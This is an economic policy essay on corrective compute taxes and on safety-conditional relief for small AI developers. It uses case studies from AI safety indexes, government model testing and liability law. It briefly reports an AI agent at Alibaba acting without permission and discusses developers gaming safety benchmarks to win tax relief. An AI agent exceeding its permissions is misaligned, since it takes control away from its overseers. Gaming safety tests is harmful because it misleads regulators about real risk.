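The way the institute chose its nine developers makes this worse. It mainly picked developers with highly capable models, but it also required at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so a European company could get in with a weaker model than an American one would need. The index has no American developer as small and as far behind as Mistral, and no small developer at the frontier. It also has no company like S, which a government might help because it could catch up with L.

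Comparing Chinese developers with each other holds country constant. Alibaba is one of China's biggest technology companies, while Z.ai was worth $7bn when it listed its shares in January 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two scored 0.87 and 0.88. DeepSeek, the other smaller company, scored 0.47, so it differs far more from Z.ai than Z.ai does from Alibaba. The reviewers thought Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts, which is a reason to think country may help explain the scores.

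Wealthy American companies can get poor grades. xAI could afford a training run as large as Grok 4's, yet it got an F. United Nations University, summarising the 2024 edition, reported an F for Meta and a D- for xAI. In December 2025, Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, counted both among the companies with some of the worst grades possible, alongside DeepSeek. By the next edition, Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Both were rich throughout, so something other than money changed their grades. xAI's failure to return the survey, for the first time since the index began, may partly explain its result.

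Anthropic shows that a young company can be more careful than older ones. It published its safety framework in September 2023, before any other leading developer, when it was two years old and much smaller than OpenAI. It also accounts for much of the score of the five companies founded since 2019, which average 1.00 with Anthropic and 0.58 without it. Its example doesn't show that most young companies are more careful, so a government deciding on relief for S can't assume that S will be as careful as Anthropic.

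### What government testers found

Government laboratories test the models themselves, which avoids some of the problems with relying on paperwork. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models were behind on performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models.

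The gap was fairly small by the following summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) rated its overall ability about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched an Anthropic model four months older. CAISI called the model's safeguards and security "mixed" because they blocked some kinds of dangerous help but allowed others.

That result weakens the case for exempting followers on the grounds that they add little risk. If a follower with weaker safeguards is four months behind the leader, defenders have four months to prepare before the ability reaches people the leader would have turned away. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so its users can remove even the safeguards that work. Releasing weights is a choice that rich companies have made too, most prominently Meta with its Llama models.

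Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American testing bodies, covers only what the model could do in cyber tasks. Such a test measures how much damage a careless developer could enable, but not how careful the developer is, because a model's safeguards can be excellent or absent whatever its capabilities.

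CAISI doesn't sample small developers neutrally either. NIST says that a presidential plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and describes the centre as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. This doesn't make the test results wrong, but the published comparisons are between Chinese companies and the American leaders, and leave out the small American start-ups that an American tax would mostly affect.

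### The leaders' own record

Large developers have had many problems in the past year. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited reports that people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, and lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's and Google's products contributed to suicides. At Alibaba, an AI agent acted without permission, though the reviewers thought the company handled the incident properly. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

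Anthropic ranked first but still faced questions over a reported link between its technology and an American strike on an Iranian school that killed around 120 girls, as Krishan (2026) describes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The company's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system.

However, counting incidents is unfair to big companies. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in more tragedies than one with a few thousand, even if each conversation is safer, and reporters and lawyers scrutinize famous companies more closely. The relevant measure for the tax is harm per unit of compute, and nobody publishes incident rates on that basis. These cases show that large companies can be careless, but not whether L is more or less careful than S.

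Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do, which makes them relevant to market entry. According to one reviewer, the leading frameworks no longer require strict precautions when rivals don't take similar ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

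In the race models, more competition makes developers take less care over safety, and some developers' policies now provide for that response. A careless entrant close to the frontier could therefore cause harm beyond that done by its own models, by giving L a reason to relax its precautions.

### Small firms in dangerous trades

Other industries have far more firms and a long record of accidents, so they provide more evidence about the effect of firm size, though that evidence is mixed. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* examined workplace deaths in American manufacturing from 1992 to 2001 and separated firm size from site size.

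| Size of firm | Deaths per 100,000 workers at sites with 1–19 workers |
|---|---|
| 1–19 workers | 3.4 |
| 20–49 | 21.7 |
| 50–99 | 24.3 |
| 100–249 | 22.7 |
| 250–499 | 14.5 |
| 500–999 | 21.4 |
| 1,000 or more | 8.2 |

Among small sites, those owned by medium-sized firms had the highest death rate and those owned by the smallest firms had the lowest. RAND found similar patterns in other sectors. Perhaps medium-sized firms use small sites for riskier jobs, or their managers are too far away to notice problems and the firms are too small to employ safety specialists. A regulator that looked only at site size would have blamed the wrong firms. Deaths at work are also an imperfect guide to AI risk, because a firm with a bad safety record may have to pay its workers more, but strangers harmed by an AI model cannot bargain with its developer.

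Firms also choose their size, sometimes to avoid paying for the harm they do. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as chemicals that cause disease many years after a worker inhales them. The damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a company time to protect itself, for example by moving the dangerous stage of production to a separate small company with few assets for a court to seize. Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether firms did this by analysing the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. In a later summary, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors.

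Entry figures can't show why each company started, and new small firms might appear in a risky sector for ordinary reasons. In some cases, though, the arrangement is clear. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes the case of Kepone, a pesticide. In 1973 Allied Chemical passed production of Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished Kepone back to it. Pesticide dust covered the floor of the plant, fumes sometimes stopped the traffic outside, and both companies were illegally discharging Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8m but never collected the money, because by then the company was worth $32.

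Alberini and Austin also examined chemical spills in the American states from 1987 to 1995, as the number of states with strict liability for clean-up grew from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability made spills less severe, after allowing for states with bad spills being more likely to adopt it. Without that adjustment, it seemed to have no benefit. They also found signs that companies were moving risky processes to smaller firms, and thought the practice was widespread.

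Shipping companies did something similar with oil tankers. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that companies owning a single ship held 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in American trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Part of that rise may have come before the 1990 law that greatly increased liability for spills. In the paper's model, if large firms have no cost advantage in production or safety, liability gives small firms one, because investors in a small firm can lose less after an accident and so will fund it more cheaply.

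They also use their model to answer the argument that a firm near bankruptcy might spend freely on safety because the money would otherwise go to its victims. They reply that sensible owners would first pay themselves that money as dividends. This reply fits an oil trader better than an AI start-up, which rarely pays dividends. But S could also keep cash from future victims by spending it on chips.

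This still leaves open whether small size or limited liability causes the carelessness. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) comes close to isolating the effect of liability. It studies a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies better protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The decision reduced how much the owners stood to lose without changing the plants themselves. Akey and Appel compared the affected subsidiaries with others before and after the ruling, and found that toxic emissions from the affected ones rose by 5–9%. These subsidiaries weren't producing more, but they seem to have invested less in pollution controls.

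### The Texas drillers

The best study of small firms comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. Owners are supposed to plug wells that run dry, but a producer that goes bankrupt leaves the state with an "orphan" well that can leak into groundwater. In June 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond, which works like insurance that pays if the producer doesn't. Bond sellers charge more to producers with weak finances or a poor safety record, so careless producers now had to pay more in advance.

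Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered introduction to compare the same month's output from producers that already needed bonds and similar producers that didn't yet. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms couldn't change them.

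Many small producers left. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share that closed each year, counting years from March.

| Producers by size | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

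These were tiny businesses. A producer in the smallest fifth sold less than about $27,000 of oil and gas a year, and the threshold for the largest fifth was only a little over $1m. According to Boomhower, the rule raised the overall exit rate by five to seven percentage points. The exit rate did not jump similarly in neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule.

Small producers had also had much worse environmental records. The smallest four-fifths broke water-protection rules at more than three times the industry's average rate per lease. After the law, their rate fell by a third and the industry's by a quarter. Departing producers left behind 65% fewer orphan wells per lease. The number of blowouts per active rig, in which oil or gas bursts out of a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. He couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies,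 so the blowout figures cover the whole state and are weaker evidence about small firms than the others.

A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that the large producers' violations hardly changed after the law. Some small producers became more careful, and those with the worst environmental records left. We would expect this if small producers had been careless because they couldn't be made to pay. If they had lacked skill, a bond would still have driven out the worst, but it would have given the rest less reason to improve.

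The law reduced the state's oil output only slightly. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of producers, and most of that production moved to larger firms with better records. In the year of the rule, small producers transferred 12.8% of their best leases to unrelated companies, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Some wells shut, but they were expensive, and their oil may not have been worth the damage.

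Even so, small producers' violation rate after the law was nearly three times the average. They tended to run the least productive leases, so the gap may reflect both worse incentives and worse wells. The bonds were also too small, covering only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). By April 2026 the state had more than 12,000 orphan wells, up 37% in a year. A campaigner told Oil & Gas Watch (2026) that companies keep selling old wells to ever smaller firms, some of which fail before plugging them.

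### From oil wells to AI models

The Texas result shows that firms with little to lose can be less careful, and that making them pay in advance helps. How far this applies to S depends on what S has to lose. A driller with $27,000 of annual sales could walk away from a leaking well and lose almost nothing. S has $200m in sales and is worth $2bn, mostly because of hoped-for future profits, which a scandal could wipe out. For accidents costing a few hundred million dollars, S is in much the same position as the large Texas producers, which were already behaving fairly well.

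In a catastrophe, L would be much like a small driller, because no AI developer could pay for the damage. Big oil companies could usually pay for the damage from a Texas well, so oil production could move to companies able to cover their mistakes. Moving compute from S to L wouldn't have the same effect. The large producers' good record is therefore weak evidence that large AI developers will be careful about the worst risks.

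Texas also had thousands of producers, so its industry stayed competitive after a few hundred left, whereas driving out S and M would leave L with no competitors.

Of these cases, Kepone may be the most relevant to AI. If L wants to run a dangerous experiment, or to release a model that its lawyers dislike, it could pay a small company to do it. If that company is exempt from the tax, L avoids the tax as well as the liability. Rules that combine companies under common control, like those for British brewers, wouldn't necessarily prevent this. In the Kepone case, former Allied employees owned Life Sciences, and Allied was only its supplier and customer. A tax authority would have to find out who paid for the work and who used the result.

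AI can involve a delay like the one Ringleb and Wiggins studied. A developer can release a model's weights and close down the following year while copies of the model keep circulating. If someone later uses a copy to cause a disaster, there may be no company left to sue.

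## Making relief depend on safety

A government could deny tax relief to a new developer until the developer shows that it is careful. The $80m credit suits this well because officials can grant, withhold or take back a single sum each year. A developer that didn't qualify would pay the full $10m on every unit of compute.

S makes $62m a year with a credit that can cancel tax but never pays out cash, and it would stay out of the market without one. Its owners would therefore accept conditions that cost up to $62m a year, or spend up to that much pretending to meet them.

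If S is careless, it can do real safety work, fake it or stay out. Say real work would cost $30m a year, while faking costs $2m plus a chance p of having to repay the $80m. S prefers real work if

2 + 80p > 30

so inspectors have to catch more than 35% of fakes. If real work would cost over $62m, S chooses between faking and staying out, and inspectors have to catch more than 75%. Both figures assume that S still has $80m when they catch it.

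The safety condition also has to be demanding. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can often do harm, so a test that nearly everyone passes is of little use.

### Passing a test

Faivre and Cen suggest cutting or cancelling the tax for firms whose systems do well on public benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy. They warn that officials would have to choose the benchmarks carefully, keep updating them and watch for gaming. Otherwise firms could score well without reducing the underlying risk much.

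A developer could train its model on questions like those in the test, or submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. Testers can make this harder by keeping their questions secret, changing them often and buying access as ordinary customers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. Using a government laboratory avoids this conflict, and S would need only a few staff to work with it.

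A harder problem is that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) favours rewarding safe developers but concedes that progress in capability can be mistaken for progress in safety. L's stronger model might then qualify for relief while S's weaker and less dangerous one failed. Testers could compare models of similar ability, or choose tests on which ability doesn't help, such as whether a model refuses to design a weapon.

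In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the tax lawyer Reuven Avi-Yonah proposes tying the tax rate itself to indices of harms such as invented facts and copyright infringement, which officials could revise as AI changes. Such indices could work for harms that happen often enough to count, but nobody can build one for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Avi-Yonah also wants each autonomous AI program to have its own company, so that the tax falls on the program and not on its owner's other business. To get owners to do this, he would make them fully liable for any program they didn't separate. This seems a mistake for a tax on catastrophic risk, because it would encourage L to put its most dangerous model in a company with few assets.

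A single pass mark would also create a notch, because $80m of relief would depend on one result. Ten tests worth $8m each would reduce the jump to $8m and give a developer that fails two of them a reason to fix those two problems.

Tying tax relief to safety is still mostly a proposal. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether Britain or the United States would enact a law before 2029 giving tax incentives to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit.

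### Rewarding safety work

Officials could instead reward what a developer spends on safety. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research, another for customers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers. Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier version circulated as *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, says the spending that counts would include staff training, alignment research and tests of whether attackers can break a model's safeguards. He reports that the categories would start broad and be refined later.

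Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) has more detail. It proposes a 25% credit for safety and security research, on three main conditions:

- the developer spends more on this research than it did the year before
- it publishes the findings, with sensitive parts removed
- it keeps a public safety framework up to date

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme, with advice from bodies such as NIST, and the law would expire after ten years.

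In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1bn of income and $40m of qualifying research, which earns a $10m credit. He describes the credit as $10m of income that the developer can exempt from tax. At the 21% federal corporate rate, that exemption would save only $2.1m, whereas a true credit would save the full $10m. A small developer might have no profits to set either against, so Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or letting developers sell it.

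Even a refundable credit of this kind wouldn't do much to help new developers enter the market. If L spends $400m on safety research and S spends $4m, L receives $100m and S receives $1m. A better way to help S would be to make the fixed credit conditional on safety work, for example by requiring every claimant to devote a tenth of its compute to such work.

Under either design, the tax authority has to decide what counts as safety work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's eight qualifying areas include fairness and how people work with AI, which cover plenty of ordinary product development. Research on making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful and easier to sell.

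Developers could also game the comparison with the previous year's spending. If the credit applies to the whole year's research, as in Haykel's example, a developer that spends a steady $40m a year gets nothing after its first year, while one that alternates between $20m and $60m spends the same total and gets $15m every other year.

Arbel replies that it would be irrational for labs to design elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies to capability research, which they already have every reason to fund. But a developer can collect the subsidy without such a scheme, by labelling more of the research it had already planned as safety work. The requirement to publish is a better defence, since outside researchers can see whether the work was any good.

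The credit for customers would be worse for S. Arbel suggests businesses might get back, say, 10% of what they pay for each token from a certified AI service. If L and S were both certified, L's customers would receive $2bn a year and S's $20m. If S couldn't afford certification, it would have to compete with a rival whose customers got a 10% discount at public expense.

### Taking the money back

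Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's recapture rule would make a developer repay its tax benefits after a serious safety failure. Officials wouldn't have to measure safety in advance, so the rule would cost a careful firm little. But it relies on the developer still having money after the failure, and it may have spent its tax credit on chips.

The government could hold back a quarter of each year's credit for four years. S would make $42m a year instead of $62m while the reserve built up, and from then on the government would always hold $80m that it could keep. That amount is small compared with the damage from a catastrophe, but large enough to discourage cheating.

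Recapture also gives developers a reason to hide failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, which reduce penalties for companies that find a violation through regular audits, report it promptly and correct it. The safe harbours would not cover some serious cases, or any case in which the company acted in bad faith. A similar rule for the credit would let S keep most of its money if it reported a problem before anyone else found it.

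### Insurance in place of the tax

The government could let a developer skip the tax if it insured itself against the harm it might do. A fair premium for full cover equals the expected harm. If that is $10m a unit, S would pay $100m to insure 10 units, the same as it would owe in tax. S would gain only if insurers thought it safer than the tax rate assumes. If they put its expected harm at $4m a unit, the premium would be $40m and S would buy the policy. A careless developer facing a premium of $150m would pay the tax instead. The offer would therefore separate careful developers from careless ones without officials having to grade them.

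This works only if the insurance policy covers all the harm, but no insurer could pay for a disaster costing $1 trillion. A developer whose AI mainly posed a risk of catastrophe could buy cheap cover for smaller accidents and escape the whole tax. To prevent that, the government could reduce the tax in proportion to the expected harm covered, so a policy that covered a tenth of the harm would cancel a tenth of the tax.

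Insurance against only part of the harm could still make S more careful. In the earlier example, S had a 1% chance of causing $10bn of harm and turned down a $20m safety measure that would have halved that chance, because its owners stood to save only $10m. With $2bn of insurance, a fair premium would be $20m, and the measure would cut it to $10m. Together with the $10m they already stood to save, S's owners would save $20m, which equals the cost of the measure. Any larger policy would make the measure worth buying, provided the insurer notices the measure and reduces the premium for it.

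Insurers may not currently be able to do that. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* reports that smaller AI vendors already buy insurance to win business customers and must adopt the safeguards their insurers require, but that insurers lack good models of the risks from frontier systems. Some insurers are withdrawing from AI altogether, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If nobody will sell S a policy, a rule that requires one shuts S out, while L might be allowed to rely on its own assets.

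Weil prefers compulsory insurance to hired auditors because insurers risk their own capital on their judgement. That's an advantage, but a catastrophe could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, so the insurer also has too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) collects cases in which insurers succeeded or failed in reducing harm. Trout argues that the outcome depends partly on judgment-proof firms, competitive pressure and behavioural biases.

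A catastrophe bond avoids the risk that an insurer goes bankrupt and can't pay. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets so that it is available if a defined disaster occurs, and the developer pays the investors a regular return. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes this arrangement and suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover before licensing a frontier developer.

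This could be expensive for S. If investors wanted 4% a year on top of what safe assets earn, $2bn of cover would cost $80m, which is the whole credit. Financial supervisors would also have to check each bond's wording, because a developer could save money by defining the disaster so narrowly that the bond would hardly ever pay out. The Texas bonds worked well partly because a leaking oil well is a familiar risk with a known repair cost.

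### Conditions on public compute

A government that lends S its own machines can see how much S uses them, keep logs, and cut off access during the year if S breaks the rules. It could require S to report serious incidents and submit its finished model for testing. It could also protect the model from theft, which would spare S that expense.

But a small benefit can't cover expensive duties. In the earlier example, three free units of chip time left S with a profit of only $1m, so duties costing more than that would drive it out of the market.

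S could also do its safe work on the public chips and its dangerous work on rented ones. Reserving the public chips for safety research doesn't prevent this. If S had already planned three units of safety research, the free chips would leave it with $15m more to spend on capability. The conditions therefore have to cover everything S does, including work on chips it pays for.

### Relief that expires

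A time limit on relief is the easiest condition to check. The tax office needs only the date when a developer first trained a sizeable model, so the developer has almost nothing to prove. A developer could restart the limit by founding a new company, so the original date would have to carry over to any company that takes on its models or senior staff.

An expiry date limits how long the public supports a developer, whether careful or careless. As the deadline approached, it might also lead S to release a model before it was ready, because S would lose $14m a year without the credit. Reducing the credit by $20m a year over four years would make the deadline less abrupt.

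The credit could instead shrink as S grows. If the government withdrew it evenly as revenue rose from $200m to $2bn, S would lose about 4.4 cents of credit for each extra dollar of revenue. This would penalize growth only mildly compared with an exemption that ends at a threshold.

S probably adds most to total risk in its early years, when temporary relief is most generous, so this relief needs a safety condition from the start.

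### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

So far the government has had to judge whether S is careful. S may believe its model is safe while officials believe it is unsafe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies what a corrective tax can do in that case.

In their model, a developer has built an AI system that may harm people who don't use it, and nobody knows how badly. The developer can release it to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of people first. A trial may reveal how harmful the system is before the developer decides whether to sell it widely. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, who can't observe what the developer believes.

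One possible tax charges the developer for damage after it happens. Suppose S would earn $50m from a release that could cause $10bn of harm. The regulator puts the chance of that harm at 1%, an expected cost of $100m. But S puts it at 0.1%, so it expects to pay only $10m and goes ahead with the release.

The alternative is to charge the regulator's estimate of $100m in advance. S then won't release the system, whatever it believes. If S expects to suffer some of the harm itself, though, the tax needs a further adjustment for S's beliefs. A compute tax is also paid in advance, so it avoids much of the problem with charging afterwards.

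But an upfront tax can still lead to the wrong amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable launch, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and wants to include too many people. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on the developer's true beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The best simple tax suits the average developer, so optimists still run trials that are too large.

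Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the trial and then decide, from the results, whether to allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. If only a trial on the whole population would be certain to reveal the harm, the best share of people to include is

(α × Λ)^(1/(1 − α))

or everyone if this comes to more than 1. Here α is between 0 and 1 and is lower when small trials are more informative. Λ is the expected benefit of what the trial might reveal, divided by the expected net harm of letting one more person use the system now. If α is 0.5 and the regulator's Λ is 0.4, the best trial covers 4% of people. A developer with a Λ of 1 would want 25%. The regulator sets the limit at 4%, and every developer that wants a larger trial goes up to the limit. The regulator never has to find out what any of them believes.

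A tax that took all the revenue of any developer exceeding the limit would have the same effect as the limit, so the paper's objection is to ordinary per-user taxes. The limit also works when developers can't pay for large damages, which is useful for a company like S.

The result depends heavily on harm rising with the number of users, but someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs only one account. The trial must also be reversible. When it isn't, as with published model weights, the regulator can only approve or ban the release based on what it already believes. The regulator's beliefs also define the best outcome, so the policy is only as good as the regulator's judgement. The limit on users doesn't address theft or accidents during training, so a government would still want the compute tax.

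### A cheaper route for entrants?

A limited release might suit S better than L. S has about 1% of the group's sales, so a limit of 4% of all potential users wouldn't restrict it for some time, whereas L would have to withhold the release from almost all its customers. The government could therefore make S's credit conditional on accepting a limited release.

Waiting for approval would be harder on S than on L. S has other costs of $130m a year, so six months without a new product could cost it $65m, while L could keep selling its older models. Companies of L's size also limit some releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

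Financial regulators have run similar schemes for small companies since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since copied this "regulatory sandbox". The economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that British companies in the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than companies outside it. If AI investors reacted similarly, approval could help S with its main problem, finding the money to keep going. However, trials of AI models could be riskier, because a dangerous model is much harder to contain than a faulty payments app.

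Guerreiro and colleagues leave fixed testing costs out of their main model. They note that, with these costs included, developers would neither test nor release some systems. A small developer has more such projects, because a $5m trial isn't worth running for a product that would earn $4m.

### Who pays for the proof

Every condition so far has some cost that doesn't depend on the developer's size. Suppose that meeting the conditions costs $20m a year, including $15m for tests. The $20m is 10% of S's revenue but 0.1% of L's, so the conditions restore some of L's advantage, which the credit was meant to remove.

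The conditions reduce S's profit from $62m to $42m, but it still enters. A developer using two units owes $20m in tax, so the conditions cost it as much as the credit saves. One using a single unit would do better to pay the $10m tax than to claim the credit. The conditions therefore exclude the smallest developers from the relief, but nobody pays more than under the flat tax, because claiming is optional. A law that required the same tests of everyone would be harsher.

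The government could pay for the tests out of the tax. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes the usual trade-off, in which audits and fines increase safety work without public money but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both safety work and profits but must be funded. Here most of the money would come from L. Testing L, M and S at $15m each would cost $45m, or 3.5% of the $1.3bn raised. Adding ten small developers would bring the total to $195m.

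The smallest developer to gain from the credit would then use half a unit instead of two. Free tests also don't make it harder to tell careful developers from careless ones, since they save both the same amount and a careless developer still has to fix what the testers find.

The difficulty is building an agency that can do the work. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress allowed up to $10m for CAISI in 2026, less than the cost of testing one developer in this example. They note that fees on tobacco companies help pay for the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco, and an AI tax could support testing in a similar way. In the 2025 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues wrote that global testing and approval would need large public investment in computing and expertise.

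A long queue would hurt S more than L, so the agency should have a deadline. If it missed the deadline, S could receive the credit provisionally and repay it if the model later failed. The agency would also need some income that didn't rise with compute use, or its budget would shrink whenever developers slowed down.

Even if public money covers the tests, S still has to pay for better security and for fixing its models. Those costs are hard to avoid, because the relief is supposed to encourage exactly this safety work.

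### Comparing the packages

A conditional credit looks like the best of the five packages below if the testers can catch most developers that cheat. If they can't, it works like an ordinary credit but requires more paperwork. The table assumes that S uses 10 units under each package, that the graduated rate gives every developer the low band, and that the exemption ends abruptly at 15 units.

| Package | S's bill | S's marginal rate | Incentive to stay small | Protection against careless entrants |
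|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tax | $100m | $10m | None beyond the price of each unit | Discourages extra compute, but keeps S out even if it is careful |
| Graduated rate | $20m | $2m up to 10 units, then $10m | Weak, though splitting into several companies pays | Poor, because a careless S gets cheap compute |
| Exemption | Nothing | Zero up to 15 units | Strong, because the 16th unit brings a bill of $160m | None, unless other laws apply |
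| Unconditional credit | $20m | $10m | None for one company, though splitting pays | Discourages extra compute, but keeps S in the market even if it is careless |
| Conditional credit | $20m plus $5m to $20m for the conditions, or $100m if S fails | $10m | None if the conditions are the same at every size, and each split company must qualify | Good if the tests measure real danger and S can repay the credit |
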